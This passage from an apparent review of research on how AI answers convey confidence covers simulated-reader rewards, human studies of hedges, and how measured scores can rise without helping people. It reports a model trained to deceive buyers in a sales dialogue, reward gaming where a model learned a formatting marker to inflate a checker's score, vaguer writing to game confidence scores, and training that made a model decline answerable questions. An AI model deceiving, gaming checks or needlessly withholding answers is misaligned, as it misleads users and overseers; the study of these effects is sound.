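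The procedure made close agreement likely. The researchers told people to ignore what they already knew and to interpret the paragraphs literally. People also saw the correct answer, because they had to mark whether the paragraph's top answer matched it. They were therefore reporting how much confidence the paragraph expressed, which is a test of comprehension. Someone who wanted to know the answer and had a hunch about it might have formed a different belief.

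The selection of readers also affects what the test can show. Of 117 people who tried a first qualifying task, 32 gave the expected answers, and the best 15 of those went on to the main task. The researchers later dropped five of the 15, and removed their work, because their judgments had stopped agreeing with Claude's. Even then, people's confidence readings for the fully trained model correlated with Claude's at only 0.63, compared with 0.89 between two people on a small sample. The test shows that careful people can find the percentages in these paragraphs, but it is weaker evidence about vaguer hedges, because most of the relevant confidence statements were numbers.

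### LACIE: a listener who accepts or rejects

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models against a simpler reader, who can only accept or reject an answer. They wanted to cover everything that makes an answer sound sure, including explicit phrases such as "I'm certain", an authoritative tone, extra detail, and invented experiences such as having seen a film at the cinema.

The researchers call the answering model the speaker and the judging model the listener. They used Mistral-7B, another small open model, for both. As the speaker, it wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. As the listener, it gave the probability that it would accept each response. They counted a response as accepted if this probability was above 0.66, the median.

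The researchers told the listener to judge only how a response sounded, but it kept using its own knowledge and accepted most of the answers it would have given itself. A hesitant response could pass because it named a familiar answer. The researchers therefore masked the answer with a placeholder wherever it appeared, leaving the listener little but the phrasing to go on. This makes the listener resemble someone who has no idea what the answer is, whereas most people have some idea and can reject a confident answer because it seems implausible.

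Comparing the listener's decisions with the correct answers gives four outcomes, which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues rank as follows:

correct and accepted = wrong and rejected > correct but rejected > wrong but accepted.

By design, the ranking counts believing a wrong answer as worse than dismissing a correct one. The researchers built about 13,800 pairs, each with a better and a worse response to the same question, and trained models to make the better response more probable and the worse one less probable.

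After training, the listener was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC rose from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.80 for the basic versions of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Models trained only to prefer correct answers, without a listener, reached 0.58–0.65, so most of the improvement came from the listener's judgments.

Training also led the models to say "I don't know" far more often, although no training example contained that response. Mistral went from leaving 1% of questions unanswered to leaving 25% unanswered. Most of these were sensible to skip, but the original model had answered a third of them correctly, and users lose those answers. The ECE reported by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excludes unanswered questions, so it doesn't reflect this loss.

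They also tested Mistral's responses on people. Five annotators accepted or rejected answers to 100 trivia questions, half of which the original model had answered correctly. The researchers excluded cases where an annotator already knew the answer.

| | Original model | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

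People accepted about half as many wrong answers, and almost as many correct ones. Five annotators is very few, and some of the improvement may come from replies of "I don't know", which nobody would accept. Still, this test is closer to ordinary use than the one by Band and colleagues, because people had to decide whether to believe an answer without knowing if it was right.

### Comparing the two rewards

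The log reward depends on exactly how much probability the reader gives to the truth. LACIE's ranking depends only on which side of a threshold the listener falls. To see where that threshold lies, give each of the two best outcomes a value of 1, a correct answer rejected a value of b, and a wrong answer accepted a value of a, where a is less than b and b is less than 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, sounding confident is better than sounding doubtful when

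p + (1 − p)a > (1 − p) + pb

or, rearranged, when

p > (1 − a) / ((1 − a) + (1 − b)).

Because a is less than b, this threshold is always above 0.5, but the ranking doesn't fix it any further. LACIE's training compares pairs instead of adding up values, so the formula is only a guide. The annotators had a scoring scheme that made it definite. They gained 1 point for each right decision, lost 1 for accepting a wrong answer and lost 0.5 for rejecting a correct one, which puts the threshold at 4/7, or about 57%. (The instructions told them to use 50%.)

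With that threshold, a doubtful claim from the ten-claim example, at 0.60, should get the same confident tone as a solid one at 0.95. The log reward, however, penalises a reader's belief of 0.95 in the doubtful claim. It is better for readers whose stakes vary because it takes account of every threshold.

LACIE has the advantage of covering cues that can't be expressed as a percentage, but some of these cues are unpleasant or risky. Asked when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, the trained model answered "December" with 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues admit that users may find this off-putting, and the same tone would be just as persuasive in a wrong answer.

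The rewards also treat missing answers differently. Band and colleagues penalise a paragraph heavily if it leaves out the right answer, so their model learned to list several possibilities. LACIE's training data contained no missing answers, so the training did not directly discourage them.

### Later systems that score only the stated confidence

Much of the work since then has trained models to give accurate confidence without simulating a reader. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) rewards a model when its numerical confidence in an answer fits whether the answer is correct. *LoVeC* (2025) does this for every sentence of a long answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) derives confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved symbols in the model's vocabulary, so the model needn't express it in words.

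For a short answer with a number beside it, scoring the stated confidence hardly differs from scoring a reader's belief, because a reader who adopts the number gets the same Brier score. The two scores differ when readers misunderstand the number or don't notice it, or when the text leaves out something they needed. *LoVeC* trains each sentence and its stated confidence together, and the model may revise a sentence to make its stated confidence more accurate. It could do so by writing vaguer sentences, which are easier to be right about, and a score for stated confidence would not show that readers had learned less.

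Rewarding a model for stating accurate confidence doesn't always change the confidence it states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a lightly tuned attempt that added a Brier score to the reward. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while its accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. This kind of training can only reinforce variation that the model already produces, and a model that nearly always states about 92% produces little. That is probably why Band and colleagues' first stage, which taught the model to use a wide range of confidence statements, is so important.

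*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to rewrite the hedges in an answer after a model has produced the answer. In one version, three small language models each rate three times how confident the answer sounds. The average rating shows how confident the wording is, and the spread shows how much readers might disagree. The researchers then correct the average using earlier answers they know to be right or wrong. Finally, they look up five hedges with ratings close to the corrected average, and a model uses these to help rewrite the answer.

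The method worked best when it started from how often 20 sampled answers agreed, reducing a version of ECE by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. Its three raters stand in for readers, so it is the closest of these methods to a reader score. However, the raters judge how much confidence the wording conveys and don't forecast answers to the questions. The rewriting model also doesn't learn from their ratings.

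*Reliable Decision Making via Calibration Oriented Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) falls between the two groups. For systems that look up documents before answering, it trains a separate forecasting function to give calibrated confidence for decisions based on those documents. Like a reader score, this training focuses on decisions, but it improves the forecast that accompanies the text, not the writing.

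### Later systems that score a reader

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, extended reader scores to whole conversations. In one of their tasks, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and view a house. Another model plays the buyer, and a third reports what the buyer believes about each feature of the house, such as whether it has a garage. The score, which they call belief misalignment, is

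(final distance from the truth − initial distance from the truth) / number of seller's turns,

where the distance is the sum of the gaps between the buyer's beliefs and the facts. If there is no garage and the buyer goes from 0.5 to 0.9 on having one, the distance grows by 0.4. If the seller never mentions garages, the buyer stays at 0.5 and that feature adds nothing, so silence counts as neither deceptive nor helpful.

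Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 of the conversations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. The stronger correlation with belief misalignment supports scoring the listener's beliefs instead of the text, at least where one side has a reason to mislead.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to keep belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score on the house task was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model. The seller's task reward was about a quarter lower (0.40 against 0.53), though the researchers say performance didn't suffer significantly. The buyer in this test was simulated, so the result doesn't show that people would be misled less.

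This reward would be unsafe for uncertain claims because adding up plain distances gives the linear score that Gneiting and Raftery warn about, which rewards making readers certain. That isn't a problem here because the seller has a list of the true features, so nothing is in doubt.

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) based their simulated reader on decisions by real people. Volunteers judged whether short social media posts were written by a person or an AI. Each post came with hints from a language model about what to look for, but no verdict. The 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and were right only 51.3% of the time, even with hints from leading models.

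They used these decisions to train a small model that predicts how people will respond to a post and a set of hints. On new posts, it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. They estimate that the highest achievable accuracy is 72.9%, because people who see the same post and hints often disagree. This estimate is rough, since it rests on about four decisions per case. They then trained Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to write better hints. The reward is 1 + ln q, where q is the predicted share of people who will decide correctly, with a floor of −5, a small penalty for length and the same kind of limit on drift that Band and colleagues used.

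The logarithm in the reward can make people's decisions less accurate. Suppose the model can tell only that a post has an 80% chance of being by an AI. The expected log reward is highest when 80% of people answer "AI", which makes 68% of decisions correct on average. If everyone answered "AI", 80% would be correct. The log score suits beliefs held as probabilities, but when applied to the share of people who choose each answer, it rewards hints that leave people divided. Shu and colleagues recommend comparing the log reward with a reward for expected accuracy.

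In a test with 693 new people, those who saw hints from the trained model were right an estimated 63.7% of the time, with a margin of error of about three points. No group judged the posts without hints, so the study doesn't show how much the hints improved on unaided judgment. The hints can also imply a verdict. For the same AI-written post, a hint about "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests a machine, while one about informal, emotive language suggests a person. Any improvement may have come from people adopting the verdict implied by the hints, without learning to spot AI writing themselves.

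Another group saw hints from a model trained in the same way, except that a language model had made the 21,263 decisions. People in this group were right 55.1% of the time, so replacing people's decisions with a model's in the training data lowered accuracy by more than eight percentage points. The language model's own decisions were right 76.4% of the time. Shu and colleagues suspect that it could already recognise AI writing regardless of the hints, so its decisions carried little information about which hints help people who can't.

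## How closely simulated readers match people

How accurate a simulated reader needs to be depends on what researchers use it for. A simulator used only to find the better of two formats just has to rank them correctly. One used to train a model must be more accurate, because the model tries thousands of wordings and learns from the simulator's response to each. Soós and colleagues' KnowledgeGain project, which scores science news by quizzing readers before and after they read it, provides one of the most detailed comparisons between a simulated reader and real ones.

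### A simulated reader modelled on 30 students

Soós and colleagues first gave the quiz to 30 science and engineering undergraduates. It covered 30 research topics, each with a news article, the abstract of the original paper, and a social media post or thread. Three groups of ten students rotated through the formats, so every student read all three formats and every topic was read in all three. This crossover design stops a strong group or an easy topic from favouring one format. The share of correct answers rose by 59 percentage points after students read news articles, 54 after abstracts and 27 after posts.

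The simulated reader is GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, prompted to follow the same steps as the students. It is given one of five personas based on how the students had answered. For example, eight of the 30 students were "heavy abstainers", who chose "I do not know" unless the answer was obvious, and four were "overconfident misreaders", who skimmed and got a key detail wrong. The model answers the questions in character, reads the text, and writes a short note of what this reader would remember. It then answers again using only the note. It gives each option, including "I do not know", a probability, and a program uses these probabilities to draw an answer at random.

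The researchers tuned this procedure until its mix of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers resembled the students'.

| When the reader answered | Error in share of correct answers | Error in share of "I do not know" |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 15 points | 19 points |
| After a news article | 10 points | 1 point |
| After an abstract | 6 points | 1 point |
| After a post or thread | 7 points | 22 points |

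The simulated reader matched the students well for abstracts and fairly well for news. After reading posts, it answered "I do not know" too often, and before reading anything, its answers were more accurate than the students'. These results may overstate the match, because the researchers compared the simulated reader with the same student answers they had used to tune it.

### Readers who know too much

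Soós and colleagues also built the simulator up one part at a time, which shows how badly a simple prompt does.

| Version | Correct | Incorrect | "I do not know" | Correlation with students' gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 41% | 24% | |
| Model answers directly | 92% | 8% | 0% | −0.06 |
| + personas | 90% | 10% | 0% | −0.04 |
| + memory note | 78% | 22% | 0% | 0.07 |
| + "I do not know" option | 53% | 9% | 39% | 0.27 |
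| + stated probabilities | 38% | 31% | 31% | 0.26 |

Telling the model to act like a student made almost no difference. The first three versions never showed uncertainty, partly because they had no "I do not know" option. When given that option, the model chose it more often than the students did but still rarely gave a wrong answer. Only the stated probabilities produced a realistic number of mistakes.

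That last step brought the overall mix close to the students' but did not improve the final column, which shows how well the simulator predicts how much people learn. On individual questions, the simulator's share of correct answers still differed from the students' by about 33 points on average, although the overall share differed by only 3. Chance explains some of that gap, since only ten students answered each question for each kind of text.

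A reader who already knows the facts is a poor judge of how an answer presents uncertainty, because omissions and overconfident errors will both look harmless. This reader will still know where Scipio died even if the text leaves it out or confidently and wrongly says he died in Rome.

More capable models don't necessarily match people better. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, had leading models take a reading test as Norwegian ten-year-olds. The models scored too high. The more capable ones matched the children's spread of scores less well, and random guessing matched it better than any of them.

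Excess knowledge can also change what a simulated person reacts to. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real chat logs to compare users' replies with simulated ones after the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A simulator based on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, pushed back after 27.1% of each.

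Luna reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. After endorsements, it pushed back 16% of the time when another model judged the assistant correct and 58% when that model judged it incorrect. For real users, the figures were 7% and 12%. In one case, Luna disputed a claim about black holes that its own character had just made. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 responded to challenges and endorsements much as people do, but pushed back far too often overall, so matching what prompts people to push back is different from matching how often they do it.

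Huang used language models to label the messages, and the challenges weren't randomly assigned, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. But the pattern would matter for hedges, because if a simulated reader responds to whether a claim is true, whatever its wording, careful wording would do little to improve a model's score. Instructing Luna to use only what the user had shown they knew reduced the effect of correctness from 41 points to 31, so most of the effect remained.

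### Articles selected with the simulator

Soós and colleagues then used their simulator to choose training data. They had a model write several news articles for each abstract, kept the articles that simulated readers learned something from, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them. New participants took the quiz before and after reading articles by either the trained model or a version of the same small model that drafted and then revised its work.

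| | Draft-and-revise articles | Articles from the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before reading | 41.0% | 42.4% |
| Correct after reading | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Gain | 44.6 points | 45.7 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain, people | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain, simulated readers | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Whether the trained model did better depends on the measure. The difference in raw gain, about one point, could easily be due to chance. The gain as a share of the possible gain rose by 0.06, which was just statistically significant. Participants preferred the trained model's articles in 87% of comparisons, another case where preference was a poor measure of how much people learned.

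The simulator underestimated the gains by about half, but its estimate of the difference between the two systems was close to the human result (0.05, against 0.06 for people). It was much worse at predicting which topics would benefit. The researchers recommend using it only during development, not as a replacement for human tests.

Even the overall improvement can't be confidently credited to the simulator. The trained model was compared with one that had no extra training, so the improvement may have come from the training itself rather than from how the researchers chose the training articles. They also compared it with a model trained on unselected articles, but only with simulated readers, who learned slightly more from the model trained on selected articles (a gain of 16.8 points, against 14.9).

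### How models read probability words

Petridis and colleagues got more encouraging results from 19 language models, at least from the larger ones. They asked each model ten times for the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 11 expressions conveys, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's averages from human surveys. The models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others somewhat higher probabilities. The biggest gap was for "possible", which the models put at 51 on average and people at 37.

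That gap could distort a model's training. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true. If a simulated reader takes "possible" to mean 51%, the model would get almost as much reward for writing "possible" as for giving the exact number, even though the average person would think the claim had a 37% chance.

A second test checked whether each model's readings were consistent. The researchers gave the model a number, asked for a word that expressed it, and later asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. A model that always answered 50 would be off by about 25 points. Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B) did worse, with errors of 26 to 28 points. The researchers couldn't distinguish Mistral-7B's results from chance.

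LACIE's listener was also a Mistral-7B model, but it judged whether to accept whole answers and didn't translate words into numbers, so this result doesn't invalidate LACIE. Small models are attractive as simulated readers because they are inexpensive to run millions of times, but they also seem the most likely to fail at translating words into numbers.

Asking for an explanation didn't always help. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. Another small model gave "almost certain" a 1% chance because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type that exact prompt. Errors like these would be hard to notice in a reward that averages over thousands of readings.

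These tests used isolated expressions, and reading a hedge in a real answer is harder. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues showing that models, and to a much lesser extent people, interpret the same hedge as a higher probability when they believe the statement it qualifies.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge how confident whole hedged sentences sound to people. The researchers compared models' estimates with crowdworkers' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was typically off by about 17 points with a standard prompt for measuring decisiveness, which is used to calculate faithfulness scores, and by about 14 with a simpler prompt. A much smaller model trained on human ratings was off by only 7.

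However, the researchers had removed ratings far from the average and kept only sentences with at least three ratings left, which discarded most of the original 50,000. The small model therefore learned to predict a typical reading, and it can't show how many readers would interpret the same sentence quite differently.

### Simulating people who update badly

Readers who interpret a hedge the same way can still form different beliefs, because people weigh new information differently. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such differences into simulated readers using equations from psychology and economics.

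All of the equations start from Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine a prior with new evidence. In the simplest variation, the reader's final belief falls somewhere between her prior and the correct belief:

belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct belief.

A larger χ means that she clings more to her prior. In "motivated updating", χ isn't fixed, because she trades accuracy off against staying close to what she already believed. A third rule, from the economist David Grether, puts separate exponents on the prior and the evidence. In terms of odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false),

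final odds = (prior odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

Bayes' rule is the case where both exponents are 1. A reader with β above 1 overreacts to evidence, and one with α below 1 neglects her prior.

The reader's prior for a doubtful claim in the ten-claim example is 0.30. Suppose the answer contains just enough evidence to justify a belief of 0.60.

| How the reader updates | Belief after reading | Added to the expected Brier score |
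|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.60 | 0 |
| Clings to her prior (χ = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.023 |
| Underreacts to evidence (β = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.024 |
| Overreacts to evidence (β = 2) | 0.84 | 0.058 |
| Neglects her prior (α = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.009 |

No single wording suits all of these readers, because those who overreact need a weaker statement and those who cling to their priors need a stronger one. A system trained only on readers who follow Bayes' rule would learn wording that is wrong for both groups.

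Cheng and colleagues tested the idea on trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A simulated court received the evidence in three rounds and decided after each whether to convict. Larger models changed their behaviour roughly as the equations predicted. When the strongest prosecution evidence came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted after one round in 55.5% of cases if told to follow Bayes' rule, 6.8% if told to stay close to its prior, and 88.0% if told to overreact. Llama 3.1 8B didn't follow the rules reliably.

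Training small models on the equations reduced their average error on settings outside the training range from 0.24–0.28 to 0.17–0.23. Those errors are still large for judging hedges, since they exceed the difference between believing a claim at 0.60 and at 0.70. Models trained only on Grether's rule also became worse at motivated updating, so learning one bias didn't help them with the other.

To test whether the simulated courts decided cases like real ones, Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's rule to the verdicts in each court session and gave the fitted values to the models. On ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 matched 80% of the verdicts, compared with 71% when it had only a persona description. Four other models also improved, by about 5 to 6 percentage points, but two Llama models did slightly worse. The fitted values came from the same sessions' verdicts, which gave them an advantage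 over the persona descriptions. The verdicts were also decisions by historical courts, so the method still needs testing on the beliefs of people reading AI answers.

### How a score can rise without helping people

A simulated reader with a steady bias can still be useful for comparing answers. If it scores every answer 10 points too high, the difference between two answers is still correct, but that difference will be wrong if the bias changes from one answer to the other. A steady bias is probably why the KnowledgeGain simulator estimated the difference between two systems better than it estimated either system's gain.

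Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, set out the arithmetic. Their "readers" are programs that find the final answer in a model's solution to a mathematics problem and mark it. Such a program can credit wrong answers or miss right ones, and its bias is the first share minus the second. Then

measured score = human score + reader bias

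and, comparing a model before and after training,

measured gain = human gain + change in reader bias.

One of their programs counted an answer only if it followed a marker of four hash signs. During training, the score of a small Qwen model rose from 11% to 75%. People who read a sample of the solutions put the real improvement at 2 to 5 points. The sample was small, so the margin of error on that estimate runs from −27 to +30, but even at the top of that range, the measured gain exceeded the real one by 34 points. The model had already been solving many of the problems before training, but the program didn't count those answers because they lacked the marker, which the model mostly learned to add during training.

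The same arithmetic applies to a simulated reader of prose. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true and a model has been calling it "about 40% likely", which both people and the simulated reader take to mean 40%. Training then teaches the model to write "possible" instead. As in Petridis and colleagues' results, the simulated reader takes this to mean 51%, while the average person takes it to mean 37%.

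| | Error with "about 40% likely" | Error with "possible" | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reader | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| People | 0.0100 | 0.0169 | −0.0069 |

Each error is the amount a belief adds to the expected Brier score. The simulated reader's error falls while people's error rises, and the difference between these changes, 0.0168, is the change in bias. One word does little harm, but training favours every wording that reduces the simulated reader's error, including wordings that do so only because the simulation is inaccurate. Band and colleagues' penalty on drifting from the original model limits this effect, but it applies to useful changes as well as mistaken ones.

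### Checks for a simulated reader

A simulated reader should predict the answers of people whose answers weren't used to build it. Balog and Bakken set some of the Norwegian children aside and compared them with the rest. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the two groups of children differed by 0.006, while leading models differed from the children by 0.63 to 0.77. Held-out people also show how well any simulator could do, since real readers don't match each other perfectly. These held-out people should also resemble the intended audience. Soós and colleagues tuned their simulator on science and engineering students, who may be a poor guide to how other people read the news.

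Simulated readers should match people on individual questions and answers, and above all in how they respond to changes in wording. If adding "probably" to a claim lowers the probability people assign to it from 0.95 to 0.70, the simulated reader's probability should fall by about as much. Comparing only the overall averages would have missed the 33-point errors in the KnowledgeGain simulator.

Using several reader models helps, but less than it seems to, because the models can share the same errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer opinion surveys as people from 12 countries and compared their answers with the real results. All six models shared 58% of the error variance, so they often agreed on the wrong answer. Much of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled out in comparisons between two countries, but the average error still fell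 only from 20 percentage points to 17.

Disagreement between the models was a better warning sign. It identified bad estimates of the difference between two countries fairly well (AUC 0.87). But after Zerhoudi removed the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, 55% of the rest were still off by more than 10 points, excluding those too uncertain to judge. These results come from surveys, not reading tests, but they suggest that agreement among simulated readers should never be the only evidence that an answer works.

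A different kind of reader can reveal more. Chang and colleagues' second program, which accepted answers without the hash signs, measured the Qwen model's gain as 5 points instead of 64. For AI answers, the equivalent might be a simulated reader trained on people's decisions, or a set of readers with different biases. Cheng and colleagues found some support for varied readers when they trained models to argue for the prosecution, though they rewarded the models for persuading rather than informing. Models that practised on courts with several kinds of bias usually changed beliefs more than models that practised only on courts told to follow Bayes' rule, including when the courts' biases were fitted to real verdicts.

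The most important check is a new test with people after training, because training produces texts that didn't exist when the simulator was validated. Zerhoudi measured the models' bias in seven countries and subtracted it in five others, which cut the error from 19 points to 13. This correction works only if the bias stays the same, and training tends to change it.

The people in this final test should read normally and be free to disagree with the simulated reader. Band and colleagues' check was weaker in this respect because they dropped people who stopped agreeing with the simulated reader. Testing people at several points during training would also show when the simulated and human scores start to diverge, after which further training is no longer worthwhile.

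## Experiments on people's confidence in AI answers

Readers of an AI answer see only the text, but the model's internal probabilities also carry information about whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how much of this information reaches readers. They asked 301 people how likely a model's answers were to be right, and compared their confidence with the model's. They measured a calibration gap, which is how much larger the calibration error is in people's confidence than in the model's. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones.

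### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

The three models are now old. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and the researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. To measure its confidence, the researchers showed it each answer again, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Participants read the question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right.

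In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations as the models normally wrote them. On the exam questions, readers' ECE was 0.26 for GPT-3.5 and 0.29 for PaLM 2, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models. Most of the readers' error was overconfidence. On the trivia questions, there was hardly any calibration gap (0.165 for readers and 0.141 for GPT-4o mini), but the discrimination gap was the widest of the three models, with an AUC of 0.59 for readers and 0.78 for the model. Measuring only calibration would have missed that readers were worse than the model at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

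Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the range of model confidence evenly, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but on only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who expected its usual 85% accuracy would have been 22 points too confident. This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because AUC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence.

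A second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each one described the model as sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and was either long, short or just that bare statement. Surer wording made readers more confident. Long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) also made them more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words) did, and short ones more than the bare statement. The extra text didn't help readers spot mistakes. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

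### Wording matched to the model's confidence

The wording in the second experiment was unrelated to the model's confidence, so readers could see "I am sure" with an answer the model had little confidence in. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues later reanalyzed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" responses if the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower, "somewhat sure" responses if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" responses if it was above 0.75.

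| | ECE: model | ECE: readers, ordinary text | ECE: readers, matched wording | AUC: model | AUC: readers, ordinary text | AUC: readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Both gaps shrank for all three models, but these results are simulated, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording matched its confidence. People who used such a system might learn to trust its hedges, which would increase the benefit. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same responses they used to measure the improvement. When they averaged over every possible pair of cut-offs for GPT-3.5, readers had an ECE of 0.203 and an AUC of 0.649, so a little over half of each improvement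 remained. A further experiment with 81 people used a different prompt to produce the hedges and gave similar results, with cut-offs chosen in the same way.

Prompting the model to explain why it was *not* sure of its answer may also have changed the content of its explanations as well as their tone. One explanation ended by naming a different option as correct, so readers who doubted the model's original answer may have been reacting to the contradiction.

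Better-calibrated confidence didn't lead to better answers. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Their accuracy didn't rise even among the responses with matched wording. Most of them didn't know the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. They might have benefited from being able to look up the answer or leave the question blank.

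### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. For each question, most participants also saw an answer that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were right.

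One group had no AI, and another saw the AI's answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, regardless of whether the answer was right.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
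|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but these changes could be due to chance. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again.

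The gain came from the questions that the AI got wrong. On those questions, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, and people who saw unhedged answers were right only 33.0% of the time. This severe overreliance probably happened because people stopped searching the internet. About 93% of the group without AI said they had used the internet for a given question, compared with 19% of the group that saw unhedged answers.

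Kim and colleagues also compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group, in an exploratory analysis.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with first-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Accuracy with impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

People who saw first-person hedges did better than people who saw no hedges, even on wrong answers that had no hedge (43.6% against 33.0%). Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers seems to have made people more careful with all of them. Impersonal hedges mainly affected the answers they were attached to.

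Participants' comments suggest a reason. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. People in the impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. "I'm not sure" is a remark about the system, and a weakness in the system is a reason to doubt its other answers too. "It's not clear" can instead be a remark about medicine.

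*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, the puzzle study that compared perfectly placed hedges with hedges based on a model's own uncertainty, cites this experiment as showing that hedges lower acceptance without improving accuracy, but that is wrong for the first-person hedges.

### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

In the puzzle study, people had less opportunity to check the AI's answers. The study used recordings of a game in which a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, without seeing what the AI does. The 210 participants took the person's role. They read the conversation up to one of the AI's messages, estimated the chance that it had picked the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move. The AI was right on about 36% of the moves.

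| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| The same, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| The AI's original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

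With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. The AI often repeated the instruction ("I placed the pink piece"), which sounds equally reassuring whether the move was right or wrong. A precise description helped a lot because participants could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding perfectly placed hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by about another 21 points, and people then did about as well as those who could see the board.

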